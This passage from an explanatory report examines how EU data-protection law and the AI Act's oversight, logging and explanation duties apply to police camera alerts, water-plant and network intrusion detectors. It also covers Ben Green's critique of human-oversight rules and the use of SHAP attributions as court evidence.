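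This right covers only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, so a control-room alert that an operator properly checks would normally fall outside it. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on that score to decide. By analogy, the right might still apply where operators confirm practically every alert. The police come under a separate directive, in which the right of access to data doesn't mention the logic of automated decisions.

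### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has more detailed rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. These rules apply to providers, who develop or sell a system, and to deployers, the organisations that use it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text with this year's changes marked. Five of the Act's articles are relevant to explanations.

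| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events and people can trace its operation |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions on accuracy, known risks, how to interpret the output and, where applicable, functions that help to explain it |
| 14 | Provider, partly through measures for the deployer | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system |
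| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, and keep logs for at least six months |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the role of the system and the main elements of a decision to a person whom it seriously affects |

None of these articles requires a feature ranking. Article 13 requires a provider to describe explanation functions only "where applicable", so a system with none could still comply if deployers can interpret its output in some other way. Article 86 concerns the decision as a whole. If Kenwood had been in the EU and the article had applied, a useful answer to Allen would have covered the flagged image, the cancellation and the principal's call to the resource officer, but would not have needed a heat map of the bag.

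Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. There is little experimental evidence that awareness is enough to prevent overreliance, and the measures that do reduce it take extra time.

### Which systems the rules cover

The Act's Annex III lists the main high-risk uses. These include several kinds of police system because, according to the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page, police use of AI involves a considerable imbalance of power and may lead to surveillance, arrest or loss of liberty. But the list covers only particular functions, such as assessing the reliability of evidence, profiling people during an investigation, and identifying them remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Software that flags an abandoned bag, a dense crowd or a gun without identifying or profiling anyone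 appears to fall outside the list, even though a false gun alert can also lead to an arrest. All eight events in the French trial were of this kind.

Live facial recognition comes under stricter rules. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Act's high-risk and prohibited categories overlap for biometric systems. Police may use live identification in public places only for a few serious purposes, such as searching for an abducted person, and even these permitted systems are high-risk. Two competent people must generally confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it, although a country can exempt the police if it considers this requirement disproportionate.

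Under the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, as summarised in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a water-plant detector is high-risk only if it is a safety component, it serves the management and operation of listed infrastructure such as the water supply, and the government has designated its user as a critical entity. The same detector could therefore be high-risk at a designated utility but not at a smaller one without that designation.

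The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page leave it unclear which AI systems count as safety components. An AI pressure sensor for drinking water is high-risk. Anomaly detection for electricity grids is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdowns, but not if a human operator checks the anomalies and the system merely enriches the operator's decisions. Most of the detectors described in earlier sections fit both descriptions.

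One of the Commission's arguments for leaving out a system that warns of outages is that a false warning does not itself cause an outage. That is true, but a missed warning could allow one. The Commission's better argument is that operators have further safeguards and do not depend on the warning. Oddly, though, if a person checks every alert, the system may fall outside the rules meant to make that checking effective.

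Network intrusion detectors are easier to classify because components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components under *Recital 55*, which explains this part of the Act. The Commission applies this to a tool that monitors a power grid's communications for intruders and alerts security staff. A detector that looks for false sensor readings at a water plant may not meet the "solely" condition if it searches for failing equipment as well as attackers.

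| System | High-risk? | Articles 12–14 and 26 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police cameras that flag objects or crowds | Probably not | No | No |
| Police cameras that identify people by their faces | Yes, where the law allows them | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
| Water-plant detector | Depends on purpose and user | If high-risk | No |
| Network intrusion detector used solely for cybersecurity | No | No | No |

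Another gap, shown in the last column, is that Article 86 leaves out all critical infrastructure systems, even high-risk ones. This makes some sense because most of their alerts concern pumps and valves, but the exception also covers a utility's decision to cut off a street's water or to suspend an employee whose account appeared to have changed a setting. The people affected would have to rely on data protection, employment or administrative law.

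### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Delays in preparing technical standards were one reason. The standards bodies published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the others were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

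Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In practice it can hardly help anyone yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them start in December 2027. On a literal reading of the transitional rule, the Act's high-risk regime applies to systems already on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore keep using an existing facial recognition system for years before anyone could demand an explanation under Article 86.

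Since February 2025, providers and deployers of all the systems in the table have had to promote AI literacy among their staff. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as best they could, and that the Omnibus now requires them only to support its development. They do not have to guarantee that any particular operator understands concepts such as SHAP values.

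### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has argued that rules like Article 14 can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that oversight protects the public only if overseers can recognise and correct wrong outputs, and that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. In his view, the requirement therefore provides a false sense of security, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

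In Cannes, one officer received about two camera alerts a minute. If one of those alerts had shown a real gun and the officer had closed it after eight seconds, the log would have recorded a correct alert and a human mistake. An investigator who saw only that entry would probably have blamed the officer, although the city had chosen the alert threshold and the staffing.

The AI Act partly meets the objection that it puts the burden on operators. Its fines are for organisations, and deployers of high-risk systems must give overseers enough training, authority and support. If these duties had covered the cameras in Cannes, the officer could have argued that nobody can oversee two alerts a minute. But cameras that only flag objects or crowds are probably not high-risk, so an officer in the same position would have no such defence under the Act. Even for high-risk systems, the Act does not control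 whom an employer disciplines or whom a newspaper blames, and each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

Human review sometimes works. Officials rejected most of the wrong passenger matches, and staff at Kenwood cancelled the gun alert within two minutes. But in both cases the reviewers had something to check besides the software's result, and they expected most alerts to be false. The officials' record also doesn't show how many of the matches they accepted were wrong, or how many of those they rejected were correct.

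Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts the system. He does not want to remove people and let the software decide. For alerts, the evidence could come from an experiment like those with the fraud analysts, in which operators handle recorded cases with known answers at a realistic pace. If they missed half of the planted errors, the agency would know that having an operator on duty is not a safeguard.

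A small town may be unable to run an experiment for every tool, as Green demands. The vendor could run one experiment for many customers, but conditions differ between customers and the vendor has an interest in good results. The demand also seems excessive for alerts that lead only to another look at a gauge, though it is much more reasonable where an alert can send armed police to a school.

### An attribution as evidence

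If a case goes to court, the explanation may become evidence. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) describes a system for producing reports on network attacks that can withstand cross-examination. The system keeps the original recordings unchanged and computes a hash of each file, a short code that would almost certainly differ if anyone altered the contents. It logs every later step with a timestamp and further hashes. The detector trains on artificial records generated from the originals, and SHAP shows which features led it to classify a connection as malicious.

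Vela and Pellicer require a forensic explanation to be faithful to the model, reproducible, and intelligible to experts without a background in machine learning. They argue that SHAP meets all three requirements. Their model is built from many decision trees, and software can compute exact Shapley values for models of this kind, so two experts with the same files and settings should get the same numbers. This is an advantage over LIME, whose random variants can produce different lists. But the values still depend on the baseline, and exact values can mislead readers about what would happen if a feature changed as easily as estimates can. Investigators, lawyers and judges may also understand the labels on a chart without understanding what the bars measure.

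Reproducibility does not make the detector right either. Vela and Pellicer's main data come from CIC-IDS-2017, the public dataset in which Jacobs and colleagues found shortcuts. A detector that relies on a quirk of the recordings will do so every time an expert runs it, and the hashes will show that nobody tampered with the files. Vela and Pellicer report that SHAP gives consistent results for real and artificial attacks, and take this as a sign that the artificial data preserve the attacks' distinguishing features. But the generator learned from the real data, so it could have copied a shortcut too.

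An expert witness could properly state, "Version 3.2 of the model gave this connection a score of 0.93. Compared with 10,000 normal connections, the packet rate accounted for 0.41 of the increase." Another expert can check every part of this. The attribution doesn't support a claim that the defendant attacked the server. To establish that, the court would need the recorded traffic, evidence of what happened on the server, and a link between the sending address and a person. The link is needed because attackers often work through other people's machines, as the NCSA attacker did.

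The score is not a probability of guilt, and it may not be a probability of an attack either. If the detector resembled the one in the opening section, fewer than 1% of its alerts would point to real attacks. A report that gives a score without the rate of false alerts omits the figure a judge most needs. The attribution can still help the defence, for example by showing that the detector relied mainly on the time to live.

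### Records for a later review

The logs under Articles 12 and 26 would help a reviewer establish what the system did. Article 12 does not require a record of what the operator did, except in remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified the result. An organisation could therefore keep complete logs that show an alert at 18:42 and its closure at 18:43, but not the reason for closing it. In the passenger case, the Court went further and required records of the human review.

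A reviewer who wants to know whether a decision was reasonable would need at least:

- the alert and its explanation exactly as the operator saw them, with the times
- the flagged data, and enough data from before and after to show what else was happening
- the versions of the model and the explanation method, with the threshold and baseline
- the other evidence that the operator consulted, and anything that was unavailable
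- the decision, the operator's reason and the name of the person responsible
- every message that passed the alert on, including corrections and cancellations
- the number of other alerts waiting at the time

The first item matters because software updates can change an explanation. If an engineer recomputes it a year later with a new baseline, the reviewer may see a different sensor ranked first and wonder why the operator ignored it. The operator should also write down the reason before the outcome is known, since almost any dismissed alert looks suspicious after an attack. Recording the queue length would protect the officer in the Cannes example, and recording the messages would have shown where the cancellation got lost at Kenwood. The French record of an offence in a railway tunnel would fail on the first item because it left out the software.

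Nobody can write a careful reason for each of 10,000 alerts. A team could require a written reason whenever a decision affects a person or a critical machine, and for a random 2% of the alerts it closes. At a minute each, the reasons for the sample would take a little over three hours to write. A colleague could then investigate the sampled alerts again, without seeing the first decision, to estimate how often the team dismisses real attacks. If real attacks are as rare as in the opening section's example, the team would have to collect samples for many weeks or add recorded attacks.

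Keeping these records for six months may be too short if a break-in comes to light a year later, or if a person learns only in court that software had flagged them. But the records also contain video of passers-by and details of employees' work, which is a reason to delete them sooner. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most of the surrounding data early and keep the complete record whenever someone acted on the alert, made a complaint or reported an incident.
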